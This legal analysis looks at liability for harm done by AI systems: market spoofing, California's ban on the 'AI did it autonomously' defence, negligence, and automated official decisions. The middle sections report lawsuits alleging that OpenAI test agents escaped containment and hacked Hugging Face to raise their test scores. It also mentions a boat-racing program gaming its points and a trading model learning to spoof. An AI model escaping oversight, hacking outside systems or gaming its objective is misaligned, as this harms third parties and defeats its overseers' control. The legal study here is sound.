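A legislature could punish people who recklessly deploy a trading model that manipulates the market. Such an offence would suit a firm that neither tests its model nor sets limits on it, because the danger is well known. But American courts cannot easily read recklessness into the spoofing offence. Its definition requires an intent to cancel, whereas another part of the same subsection expressly covers "reckless disregard" for orderly trading just before a market closes, which suggests that Congress chose to leave recklessness out of the spoofing definition. Recklessness fits price fixing even less well, because it is hard to see how two petrol stations could recklessly agree. A legislature would have to create a different offence, and might reasonably set a penalty lower than three years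 in prison.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept in a similar form after leaving the EU, covers orders that give or are likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can penalise a firm for such orders without proving that anyone intended to mislead, although the firm can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A firm whose trading model learned to place such orders would therefore be at serious risk of a penalty, even if nobody had looked at the model's trades. Criminal offences generally still require intent.

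Purpose still matters under an effects rule. Anyone could trade against Coscia's orders, so they were misleading because he did not want them to trade. With a learned model, the regulator would have to rely on the pattern of orders instead, such as large orders that regularly appear opposite small ones and are cancelled when the small ones trade. That pattern should be enough to distinguish the model from a pension fund that places one large order and withdraws it when bad news arrives.

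An effects rule for the petrol stations is much harder to write. A high price can be lawful, so a court could not find $3.50 unlawful without deciding what the programs should have charged. A regulator could more easily restrict how the programs work, for instance by limiting how quickly they may respond to a competitor's price.

**Purpose inferred from behaviour.** Gervais and Nay defend their proposal to treat some AI conduct as intentional by pointing out that courts have never needed to look inside a defendant's mind. Courts infer intent from conduct, and attribute it to companies that have no minds at all, much as Bant would find a company's intention in its systems. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, list the five factors that Gervais and Nay would have courts consider:

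- autonomy and initiative, meaning the gap between what a person directed and what the system did;
- goal persistence, or whether the system kept pursuing an objective despite obstacles;
- inducement of reliance, or whether its designers meant it to win trust or emotional engagement;
- opacity, or whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour;
- deployment context, including whether the setting is high-risk or the users are vulnerable.

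Goal persistence is the most useful of these for the trading model. If the exchange limited order sizes and the model responded by splitting its decoys into smaller ones, it would be natural to say that the decoys had a purpose. Initiative is more awkward, because a large gap between the trader's instructions and what the model did suggests that the scheme originated with the model, but is also the trader's best evidence that the scheme was not his.

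The other factors are better reasons to hold someone liable than evidence of purpose. Inducement of reliance is more relevant to a companion chatbot than to a trading model, whose developer was not trying to win anyone's trust. Opacity seems to weaken the case for intent, because if nobody can explain why the model cancelled its orders, a court should be less confident that it did so to deceive.

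Lee and colleagues present the factors as a framework for civil claims, not an established legal test, and the factors probably do belong in civil cases rather than criminal ones. A civil court could reasonably order the firm to compensate the traders it misled, since the firm chose to use the model and kept the profits. A criminal court could imprison the trader only by treating the model's purpose as his, even though he neither chose it nor knew about it.

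## When an AI agent does harm that nobody ordered

If a trading model learns to spoof without anyone intending it, a criminal court may have nobody to convict. People who sue over accidental harm are often better placed than prosecutors, because many civil rules do not require anyone to have chosen the harmful act. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, describes a program that caused collisions its developer had not chosen. The developer built it to play a boat-racing video game and gave it the goal of scoring points. It scored more by circling in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire than by winning the race.

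Suppose that a company let the same program steer a real boat, and it rammed a fishing boat. The owner of the fishing boat could not find anyone who had decided to ram it, but in a negligence claim she would not need to. She could argue as follows:

1. The company created a risk by letting a program that pursued points steer a boat.
2. A collision is the kind of harm that a reasonable company would have expected.
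3. The company failed to take reasonable precautions, such as testing in empty water or fitting a remote cut-off.
4. The collision happened because of that failure.

All four steps concern what people did before the collision, so the court doesn't have to ask who decided to ram the boat.

As with the Law Commission's household robot, the second step is easy to prove if the court describes the harm broadly enough. If claimants can nearly always prove it, courts will have to rely on the third step to separate careful companies from careless ones. How much care is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the harm appeared beforehand. A company that knows in general that such programs misbehave has reason to test the boat, and if the boat had a near miss the previous week, the company has reason to keep it in the dock.

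A court can therefore often hold a company liable for harm that was foreseeable, even if nobody chose it. The court then finds that the company carelessly created a risk, not that it deliberately rammed a boat. That finding is enough to award compensation, but not to show that the company broke a rule that forbids only knowing or intentional conduct.

### The excuse that California removed

California's Civil Code section 1714.46 took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The statute defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which covers a language model but probably not a tax office's letter template.

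The section expressly allows the defendant to present:

- any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability";
- evidence that another person or organisation was partly at fault.

An affirmative defence is a reason the defendant should escape liability even if the claimant proves her case, for example because she sued too late. If such a defence is removed, she must still prove her case.

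Suppose an estate agency's AI agent tells a buyer that an engineer inspected a roof last month, when nobody did. Under section 1714.46, the agency cannot defend itself by saying that the AI agent made this up on its own. If the buyer sues for negligence, she has to show that the agency took too little care over what its AI agent told people. If she sues for fraud, she generally has to show that somebody at the agency knew the statement was false, or made it without caring whether it was true. The fraud claim will probably fail if no employee knew anything about the roof. The agency can still say "none of us knew", because that denies something the buyer must prove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) also notes that claimants must still establish every element of their claims.

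The argument that "the AI did it by itself" is hard to separate from the argument that "nobody could have expected this". The Assembly committee quoted another committee's view that the bill sought to prevent defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The enacted statute cannot go that far, since it allows evidence about foreseeability. The most sensible reading is that a company may try to show that no reasonable developer would have expected this kind of harm, but may not use the program's independence itself as an excuse. The section would probably also stop a company from arguing that a rogue AI had acted outside its duties, as an employer might argue about an employee who was pursuing personal business.

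### Arguments for and against the statute

The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, did not want to wait for the courts. It told the Assembly committee that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability law as a corner shop. CITED, a technology and democracy group, argued that those who benefit from AI must also accept its risks, but called the bill a small step because it would not make anyone's case easier to prove.

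The trade group Chamber of Progress objected that the bill would limit defenses before anyone has settled when claimants may sue. Another trade group, TechNet, feared that the bill would create strict liability in practice, because companies could no longer argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they had designed the system carefully or that the user had made a mistake. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned the Senate committee that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault.

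The version that both committees analysed contained only the ban. The final statute protects all three kinds of evidence TechNet and the Chamber mentioned, so it largely meets their objection. Chamber of Progress still has a point, because the statute treats developers, modifiers and users alike and has no rule for how a court should divide the blame among them.

Both committees doubted that the argument that the statute forbids had ever worked. Their main example was Air Canada, which may not have made it. The statute may therefore change few results, though it could save claimants the expense of defeating a bad argument. The Assembly committee thought the statute might matter more once an AI did something that its owner did not want and that nobody could trace to a human design choice.

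### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The main fact, that its agents entered another company's servers, therefore seems undisputed.

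Other details come from two lawsuits, which draw partly on OpenAI's own reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports an allegation that about 700 agents took part to get data that would improve their scores in a hacking test. If so, the incident resembles the boat race, because OpenAI set the test and the agents found a way to score better that nobody had asked for. The published accounts of the lawsuits mention no claim that an employee ordered the attack.

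Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued them in the same court seven weeks later, but on quite different legal theories.

| | LASST | California |
|---|---|---|
| Date of complaint | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Legal basis | Computer-access law, enforced through the Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law |
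| What OpenAI allegedly did | Entered Hugging Face's computers or caused the entry | Tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it |
| Main mental element | Knowledge | Mostly what OpenAI should have expected |
| Harm | Staff time that LASST diverted from other work | Danger to the public |
| What the claimant wants | Injunction and legal fees, but no damages | Injunction, an end to the nuisance, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation |

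### What LASST has to prove

LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which Amazon also used against Perplexity. The Act applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. LASST says that OpenAI broke this law and that doing so was an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

**The act.** Because the words cover causing access, LASST does not have to show that OpenAI itself entered Hugging Face's servers. According to the complaint, OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, also reports an allegation that OpenAI gave its agents tasks they could not solve as intended. An agent that can hack, runs without those classifiers and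 cannot solve its task as intended is fairly likely to look for a way around the rules, so LASST has a good argument that OpenAI caused the intrusion.

**Knowledge** is a much harder question. Lotz reports that the complaint alleges that OpenAI's *agents* knowingly entered the servers, and also that its employees or officers caused the entry "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness roughly means strongly suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirmation.

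Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint quotes an independent investigation, in which some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". But, as with the AI agent that ordered the $9 laptops, a program's notes do not automatically count as its company's knowledge. Section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it does not make what they wrote count as OpenAI's knowledge.

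LASST therefore needs evidence about people. Its most promising allegation concerns the days before the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI took a compromised part of the test environment offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. Restarting the tests looks much like wilful blindness if employees understood on 5 July that agents had already reached the internet, but it looks careless if they thought they had fixed an internal fault. Employees' messages from that week may therefore be more important evidence than anything the agents wrote. However, even an employee who knew that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's systems did not necessarily know that they would enter anyone else's.

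**Injury.** Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, so LASST must show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted "dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, other organisations and the public about the incident. Relying on this injury may also affect whether section 1714.46 applies, because the section forbids the autonomy argument only about harm "to the plaintiff". OpenAI could argue that its agents did nothing to LASST, whose staff chose how to spend their time. A court might well reject such a literal reading, but the problem would not have arisen if Hugging Face were the plaintiff.

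LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. This order would have the same difficulty as the claim, because OpenAI might not be disobeying it if agents escaped again and no employee knew. LASST also asks for a ban on unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public. That ban could cover how OpenAI runs its tests, but the court would have to decide which practices count.

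### What California has to prove

A public nuisance is, roughly, something that interferes with a whole community's safety or comfort, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

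The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, but not that it knew they were inside Hugging Face. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. For the state's claim, which is based on foreseeability, it may be enough that OpenAI missed signs that a reasonable company would have noticed, while LASST needs to show that OpenAI ignored them.

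The state also relies on other incidents. It says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

These incidents are useful evidence, but what they prove depends on when they happened and when OpenAI learned of them. According to Constantin, the attack on RubyGems happened in May but came to light only after July. If nobody at OpenAI had noticed it before the July tests, the state cannot use it to show what OpenAI knew when it ran them. The state could still use it to show that OpenAI was monitoring its agents so poorly that it missed a warning. The figure of 80 has the same weakness, because an escape makes the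 July attack more foreseeable only if it happened earlier. A later escape would still support an injunction by showing that the danger continues. The state will also have to show how serious the incidents were, since an agent that briefly ignores an instruction is a much weaker warning than one that enters another company's database.

The nuisance claim is also difficult because a court may hesitate to treat an attack on one company, Hugging Face, together with the risk of further attacks, as an injury to the whole community. The claim will look less artificial if the state can show that OpenAI's agents have affected more outsiders.

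California's second claim largely avoids the question of whether the agents' acts were OpenAI's, because it concerns statements that people at OpenAI made or approved. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. California could make this claim even if the agents had escaped and done no damage. OpenAI could still argue that the statements were accurate when it made them, or that they were too general to mislead anyone.

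### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit", though it described the intrusion as a serious incident. In response to California, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

If no laboratory can reliably contain its most capable agents, OpenAI can argue that it was no less careful than its competitors. But it can hardly argue that the attack was unforeseeable if every laboratory has identified the danger. The tests could still have been unreasonable, because a reasonable company that didn't know how to contain an agent might remove the filters only on machines with no connection to the outside world, or postpone the test.

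According to Boone, Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. These measures are relevant to whether a court should grant an injunction, because the court will want to know whether the danger persists. They are less relevant to penalties for what OpenAI did in July.

No court appears to have ruled on either suit, so the claims about what OpenAI knew and how careless it was are still allegations.

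### When the developer is also the user

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit treated the AI agent as the shopper's tool. No shopper was involved at Hugging Face, where OpenAI built the model, designed the test and ran the agents. If only a person can access a computer, and a person was using these agents, that person was OpenAI. The route of the data also seems to favour LASST, since OpenAI's agents did not reach Hugging Face through a customer's browser.

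But here too, perhaps nobody did the act. A shopper who asks for detergent is using the Assistant to visit Amazon, but OpenAI was using its agents to take a test. It could argue that it did not use them to enter Hugging Face, just as a motorist whose brakes fail does not use his car to run a red light. LASST would reply that brakes fail without warning, whereas OpenAI had removed the filters itself. That reply is persuasive about causation, but the statute also requires knowledge.

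The tool argument also makes that knowledge harder to prove. If the agents are only tools, LASST can attribute the intrusion to OpenAI, but it cannot easily use the agents' reasoning as evidence of a guilty mind, because a tool doesn't know anything. If LASST instead treats the agents as able to know they were doing wrong, they begin to look like independent actors, and LASST needs a new reason to attribute their knowledge to OpenAI. Section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from using the agents' independence as a defence, but it does not provide that reason.

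The Ninth Circuit also resolved doubts in Perplexity's favour because the federal anti-hacking law is a criminal statute. California's computer-access law is part of the Penal Code, so OpenAI can ask for the same caution. But LASST sued in a state court, which does not have to follow a federal court's reading of California law, so it can argue that the Ninth Circuit gave too little weight to the words about causing access.

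The tool argument is much less of a problem for California, which alleges that OpenAI handled something dangerous carelessly. That claim hardly depends on whether the dangerous thing is a tool or acts on its own. The state's repeated allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents supports a claim about unsafe testing. The same allegation could hurt LASST's case, because OpenAI could say that it was not using, let alone knowingly using, agents it no longer controlled.

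The legal position would be different if a customer had run the test. Suppose a security firm licensed OpenAI's model, switched off the filters and set the agents a problem, and the agents broke into a hospital's network. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the firm, if anyone, would probably be the one that accessed the hospital's computers. Under section 1714.46, neither company could blame the agents, but each could offer evidence that the other was at fault. The hospital would have a better claim against OpenAI if OpenAI had known that the model tended to escape from tests and had licensed it without a warning.

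## Decisions that the law reserves for a person

Someone who receives a computer-generated letter from a government office often needs to know whether the letter has legal effect. Public authorities have only the powers that the law gives them, and statutes often give a power to a particular official, such as a minister, a tax officer or a judge. If someone without that power makes the decision, it may be void, as if it had never been made. A program is not an official, so a decision it makes alone may also be void.

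A legal requirement that a person make the decision can help either side. A taxpayer fined £1,000 by a computer would want the fine to be void, while the tax office would want the same for a computer's decision to waive £300,000 of interest. The result depends mostly on the wording of the statute that confers the power. European and British data protection law separately limits automated decisions, including those made by companies.

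### The waiver that nobody considered

In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent Joseph Pintarich a bill for A$1,156,787.72, after he had failed to file his tax returns on time for four years. About A$821,000 of this was tax and about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The Federal Court of Australia later described what happened next:

1. In early December, an official named Ian Celantano discussed the request with Pintarich by telephone. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich had to pay the tax in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank.
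2. Celantano typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter dated 8 December. In it, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January, a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and he could not explain afterwards how the sentence about interest had got there.
3. The bank lent Pintarich money on the strength of the letter, and he paid the full amount on 30 January 2015.
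4. In May the office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded another A$344,604.90. A year later it waived part of the interest.

Pintarich argued that the office could use its power only once. If the December letter had already waived the interest, nobody could lawfully make a less generous decision later. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, agreed with him about what the letter appeared to mean. But they held that a decision to waive interest has two elements:

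- a mental process of reaching a conclusion;
- an outward expression of that conclusion, such as a letter.

The letter outwardly expressed a conclusion that Celantano had not reached. He wrongly believed he needed a senior colleague's approval to waive more than A$75,000, and he kept considering the request for months after the letter.

The majority took the two elements from a case about a refugee tribunal. A member of the tribunal had signed his decision and handed it to the staff before the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments. Nobody doubted that the member had reached a conclusion, so the court only had to decide whether he had done enough to make it final. That test works well when only the paperwork is in doubt, but it is less obviously right when a bank has lent money because of the paperwork and nobody had reached a conclusion.

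The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and might make it harder for people to rely on official letters. But they said the situation was "unlikely to arise very often", and that an office would usually need evidence before it could disown a letter. Celantano had good evidence, because he had written notes of his telephone calls a few days before the letter went out.

### A correct letter that is equally unread

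The majority did not require anybody to read the letter. Pintarich would have won if Celantano had considered the request properly, decided to waive the interest, typed in the right figures and then sent the letter unread, because the letter would have expressed a conclusion that an official had reached. The real letter gave Pintarich until 30 January to pay, and the majority accepted that Celantano had decided to give him that time. The letter therefore contained a valid decision about the deadline but no decision about the interest.

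Pintarich had no way of knowing whether an official had thought about the interest, because the letter's wording would have been the same either way. Only the official could tell him, and the official's employer stood to gain A$344,604.90 if the answer was no.

Suppose instead that Celantano never considered the interest, but the template happened to produce the waiver he would have granted if he had. Any careful official would have sent the same letter, but under the majority's rule it would still not be a decision. This is because the statute allowed a waiver only if the office was *satisfied* of certain things, for example that special circumstances made it fair and reasonable. Parliament required somebody to make that judgement, and nobody had made it, even though the template produced the right result.

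The rule can also protect taxpayers. If the template had produced a refusal that nobody had considered, Pintarich could have said that his request was still undecided. The computer's letter would not have met the officials' duty to consider it.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr would have treated the tax office's letter as a binding decision. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong contents and signs it without checking. That official has still sent a decision, even if it is not the one he meant to send. Kerr would ask whether the official was working within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Under this test, people could still safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, even if it came on official paper. But dealing with Pintarich's request was Celantano's job,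 and he had the authority to grant it.

Kerr thought it artificial to treat half of the letter as a decision and ignore the rest. The majority replied that the deadline and the interest were separate questions, each needing its own conclusion. Kerr considered them intertwined, since Celantano had agreed to the deadline while dealing with the request about interest. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, because government departments were already leaving so many decisions to automated systems. He thought that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

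Kerr's approach is fairer to people who rely on official letters, but it could be expensive. A fault in a template might waive interest for 50,000 taxpayers at once, and other taxpayers would have to make up the money. Kerr mentioned that if an official makes a serious legal mistake, the authority may be entitled to treat the decision as invalid and make it again, but the office had chosen not to use this argument. It could have argued that Celantano had waived the interest without considering what the statute required, which would have been a more natural description of the mistake than saying that he had decided nothing.

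Pintarich might also have had a better argument in contract or in estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The judges asked his lawyers about both during the appeal. His lawyers then tried to add them, but all three judges refused because he had not raised them at the trial, where the office could have answered them with evidence. Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada on reliance, and nobody in that case asked whether an employee had decided to offer the discount.

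Australia's High Court refused in October 2018 to hear a further appeal (Huggins, 2018, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*). A senior tax official told senators that the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

### When a statute lends the computer an official's authority

A legislature can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's decision counts as an official's, which lawyers call deeming. Huggins cites a journalist's 2017 list of 29 provisions that let computers make decisions for officials in 11 Australian federal agencies. Under the Migration Act, for example, the immigration minister can arrange for a program to make certain decisions, and the law then treats the minister as having made them. The statute in Pintarich's case had no such provision.

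A decision that the law deems to be the minister's can still be wrong. If the program applies the wrong test, the law treats the minister as having applied it, and a court can set the decision aside.

How acceptable it is for a statute to treat a program's decision as an official's depends on the decision. Kerr's example was Australia's Business Names Registration Act. A program can compare a proposed business name with the names already on a register about as well as a clerk can. A statute could also deem an official to be satisfied that it was fair to waive a man's interest after a 12-year divorce, but nobody would actually have considered whether it was fair, which is the question Parliament thought important.

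### British fines that came from a computer

In Britain, the people who argued that no official had made the decision were mostly taxpayers. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), automatically sends out penalties for late tax returns. But under section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970, "an officer of the Board" imposes certain penalties and sets them at the amount that is, "in his opinion", correct or appropriate.

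Khan Properties filed its tax return about six weeks late and appealed against the penalty. In 2017 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears most tax appeals first, held that section 100 required a "flesh and blood human being" to decide on the penalty, according to Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017). An officer could let a computer carry out that decision, but HMRC's own manual showed that the computer issued such penalties by itself. The judge also thought that the notice should name the officer, so that the taxpayer would know where to send an appeal. Ross Martin's *Computer not permitted to issue penalties* reports that the notice came from "CT Services", which the judge thought unlikely to be a person.

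In *Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2018), a First-tier Tribunal judge gave HMRC a chance to name the officer who had decided on three penalties of £250, £500 and £1,000. More than two months later, HMRC replied that its computer had issued them automatically, in line with its policy on late returns, and that it could not name anyone. The judge cancelled the penalties after finding that no officer had determined them.

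HMRC might have argued that whoever wrote the policy had decided on the penalties in advance. An argument of this kind succeeded in the Upper Tribunal's *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Rogers and Shaw* (2019), though for a different power. Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw had received penalties for late returns. The lower tribunal cancelled them because no named officer had signed the original notices requiring the two men to file. HMRC then explained to the Upper Tribunal how it sent such notices:

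1. A team of officers writes criteria for who has to file a return and keeps them up to date.
2. A computer searches HMRC's database for taxpayers who meet the criteria.
3. Officers check a sample of 200 cases by hand.
4. HMRC sends the electronic notices itself and pays a contractor to post the paper ones.

The Upper Tribunal held that the statute required a notice to file a tax return to have an HMRC officer's authority, but the notice did not need to carry an officer's name or signature. A police constable, for example, could not order someone to file a return. HMRC's officers could choose the criteria and let a computer find the people who met them, and they did not have to post the notices themselves.

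That is a sensible reading of a power to ask people for tax returns. Once officers have decided that, say, everyone with a certain level of income must file, they have no judgement left to exercise about a particular taxpayer. The argument would have been weaker in the penalty cases, because section 100 refers to the officer's opinion about the right amount. It would not have helped Pintarich, because nobody had adopted a policy of waiving interest for people in his position.

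The reasoning also depends on officers having written the criteria. If HMRC trained a model on old cases to pick out people who probably owed tax, officers would have approved the model but might be unable to explain the criteria it used. They would have authorised a method of choosing people without deciding whom to choose.

### Parliament changes the rule for the past as well

Parliament responded with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020. HMRC can now do anything that an officer can do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same legal effect. The law treats the section as always having been in force. Rulings that taxpayers won on this point before 11 March 2020 still stand, unless a higher court later reversed them.

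The case of Peter Marano suggests that the changes did more than clarify the law, although Jesse Norman, the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that they "merely clarify legislation" (TheyWorkForYou's *HMRC* (2020)). HMRC had charged Marano a £574,422 penalty for filing a return late. To prove that an officer was involved, it produced records of what its system had sent, but no witness to explain any officer's part. The First-tier Tribunal inferred that officers must have programmed the computer, since it would not have programmed itself. The Upper Tribunal called this speculation and would have decided for Marano without section 103.

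The Court of Appeal ruled against Marano in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024). Lady Justice Asplin held that the section had moved the focus from the officer to HMRC as a body, so HMRC had to prove only that the notices were its own, which Marano did not dispute.

The law firm Travers Smith, in *Section 103* (2020), had read the new law as allowing HMRC to use AI. Asplin disagreed, remarking that the section "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". Both sides accepted that none of HMRC's computers made decisions themselves, and the court did not decide whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement.

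A limit of this kind is reasonable, but the words "a computer or otherwise" give it little support. It may also be hard to enforce. Before 2020 a taxpayer could make HMRC prove that an officer had been involved, which might have revealed that a learned model had chosen the penalty. HMRC no longer has to prove this, so a taxpayer who suspects that a model was used would need another way to find out.

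### An American rule that favours the computer

Since 1998, United States law has required the immediate supervisor of the official who first decides on a tax penalty to approve it personally in writing. The rule does not apply to a penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means" (Tax Notes, *Sec. 6751 Procedural requirements*), so a penalty without this approval may be valid because no person decided on it.

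Craig and Maria Walquist did not report some of their pay for 2014. A computer at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found the missing income by comparing their return with other records, and added a penalty. They did not answer the letter proposing the changes, so no employee examined the penalty. Fox Rothschild's *Tax Court Holds That Supervisor Approval Requirement Does Not Apply to Penalties* (2019) explains that the US Tax Court exempted the penalty from needing a supervisor's approval because no human had reviewed it. The Walquists had to pay the penalty, and another $12,500 for repeatedly making frivolous arguments.

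A computer imposed both penalties, which spared Khan Properties from paying but left the Walquists having to pay, because the statutes differ. Section 100 gave a British officer discretion over the penalty and required him to use it. Congress was worried about how American officials used the discretion they already had. According to the Federal Register, the Senate committee behind the rule thought that officials should impose penalties only where appropriate and not use them as bargaining chips. A program that applies a fixed percentage to a shortfall does not bargain, so a supervisor has little to check.

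The explanation is less convincing when a penalty calls for judgement. At a hearing on proposed IRS rules, a witness named Carpenter objected that the exception let the agency's automated system penalise people for negligence, according to Tax Notes. She wanted to limit it to penalties that depend on a true-or-false question. The Walquists' penalty was close to that, because a computer can subtract the income someone reported from the income that employers reported. The penalty for a company's late return, to which the US Tax Court applied the same exception later in 2019, was also close. Carelessness is harder to establish this way, because a taxpayer may have had a good reason for the mistake that does not appear in any database. The final rules, issued in December 2024, kept the exception for any penalty calculated automatically (EY, 2025).

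The exception also has the odd effect of giving the least protection to people who ignore their mail, who may be the least able to protect themselves. If the Walquists had answered the letter and an employee had considered their reply before keeping the penalty, the IRS would have found it much harder to argue that a computer alone had determined the penalty. A supervisor would then probably have had to approve it.

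### The visa officer and the software

Canada's Federal Court faced the more common situation, in which an official and a program both contribute to a decision, in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023). A visa officer had refused the applicant a work permit with the help of Chinook, software that helps immigration officers process applications. The applicant argued that the decision was unfair because it rested on AI.

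Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had helped assemble the material, but found on the evidence that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. He then asked whether the refusal was reasonable, as a court would with any other, and upheld it. In his view, whether the officer had used AI did not determine whether the decision was reasonable.

This is a good answer to the argument that any use of AI spoils a decision. An officer who reads a summary on a screen can still think about the application, just as Celantano could have thought about the interest before he opened the template. But much then depends on the reasons the officer gives. If the software leaves out a bank statement and the officer writes that the applicant has no savings, a judge can find the mistake by comparing the reasons with the file. If the software instead affects which applications the officer reads carefully,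 the reasons may look sensible, and the applicant may never learn why the officer spent only two minutes on hers.

### Judges who used chatbots

A judge's power to decide a case is among the powers that most clearly belong to a person. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, was deciding whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's treatment. He asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether such a child was exempt from paying for therapy. He ruled in the child's favour and included the questions and answers in his judgment.

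Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024. It considered whether ChatGPT had replaced the judge and found that it had not, because the judge had reached his decision and given legal reasons for it before consulting the chatbot. The court did not ban such tools, but it held that judges must not let them replace their own reasoning, must be open about using them, and must check the output. It also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to write guidelines.

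The Colombian court, like the Australian majority, wanted a person to have reached a conclusion. The Colombian court was easier to satisfy because the judge had published his questions to the chatbot and his legal reasons were sufficient without its answers. Whether a judge consults a chatbot before or after deciding is less reliable evidence of who decided than it seems, because a judge who asks afterward may still change his mind if the answer surprises him, and one who asks at the start may reject everything he reads.

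In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a robbery conviction. The trial judge's written judgment included a sentence, evidently from a chatbot, about a section being ready to copy and paste. The appeal court could not tell how much of the text was the judge's own. It also could not reconstruct how he had reached the verdict, because there was no record of what he had asked the chatbot. It ordered a new trial before a different judge.

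The Esquel judge may have decided on the verdict himself and used the chatbot only to improve his prose. That might have satisfied the Australian majority's test, because he would have reached a conclusion and the judgment would have expressed it. Celantano's deadline for Pintarich was valid even though Celantano had not read the letter that contained it. But a criminal court must give the defendant reasons as well as a verdict, and a man facing two and a half years in prison needs to know why the judge believed the evidence against him. If a chatbot wrote the explanation, he cannot tell whether it gives the judge's actual reasons or only plausible ones.

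## How much human involvement makes a decision human

In many organisations a program recommends and a person approves. The visa officer in *Haghshenas* gave reasons that a judge could check, but other officials only click "approve". European and British data protection law restricts solely automated decisions, which are decisions without meaningful human involvement. A decision that a person signed can still be solely automated if that person was rubber-stamping, which means formally approving a program's output without really examining it.

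Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application and an employee called Helen has to confirm the rejection. Courts and regulators have no agreed checklist for deciding whether Helen's involvement was meaningful, but they tend to look at five things:

- **Authority.** Can Helen approve the loan anyway, and would her manager hold it against her?
- **Competence.** Does she know enough about lending, and about the program's weaknesses, to notice a mistake?
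- **Information.** Does she see the applicant's file, or only a score?
- **Time.** Could anyone have read the file as quickly as she confirmed the rejection?
- **Departures.** How often does she disagree with the program?

The first three come largely from guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2017. The guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British report on public services, likewise requires human review to be "timely, meaningful, and competent" and more than a token gesture.

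Strength in one factor does not make up for weakness in another. If Helen is an experienced lender with full authority but has two seconds for each file, she has no time to use her experience. If she has all afternoon but only a senior colleague can overrule the program, she can study the file but can only pass on the program's decision.

### When the recommendation is already the decision

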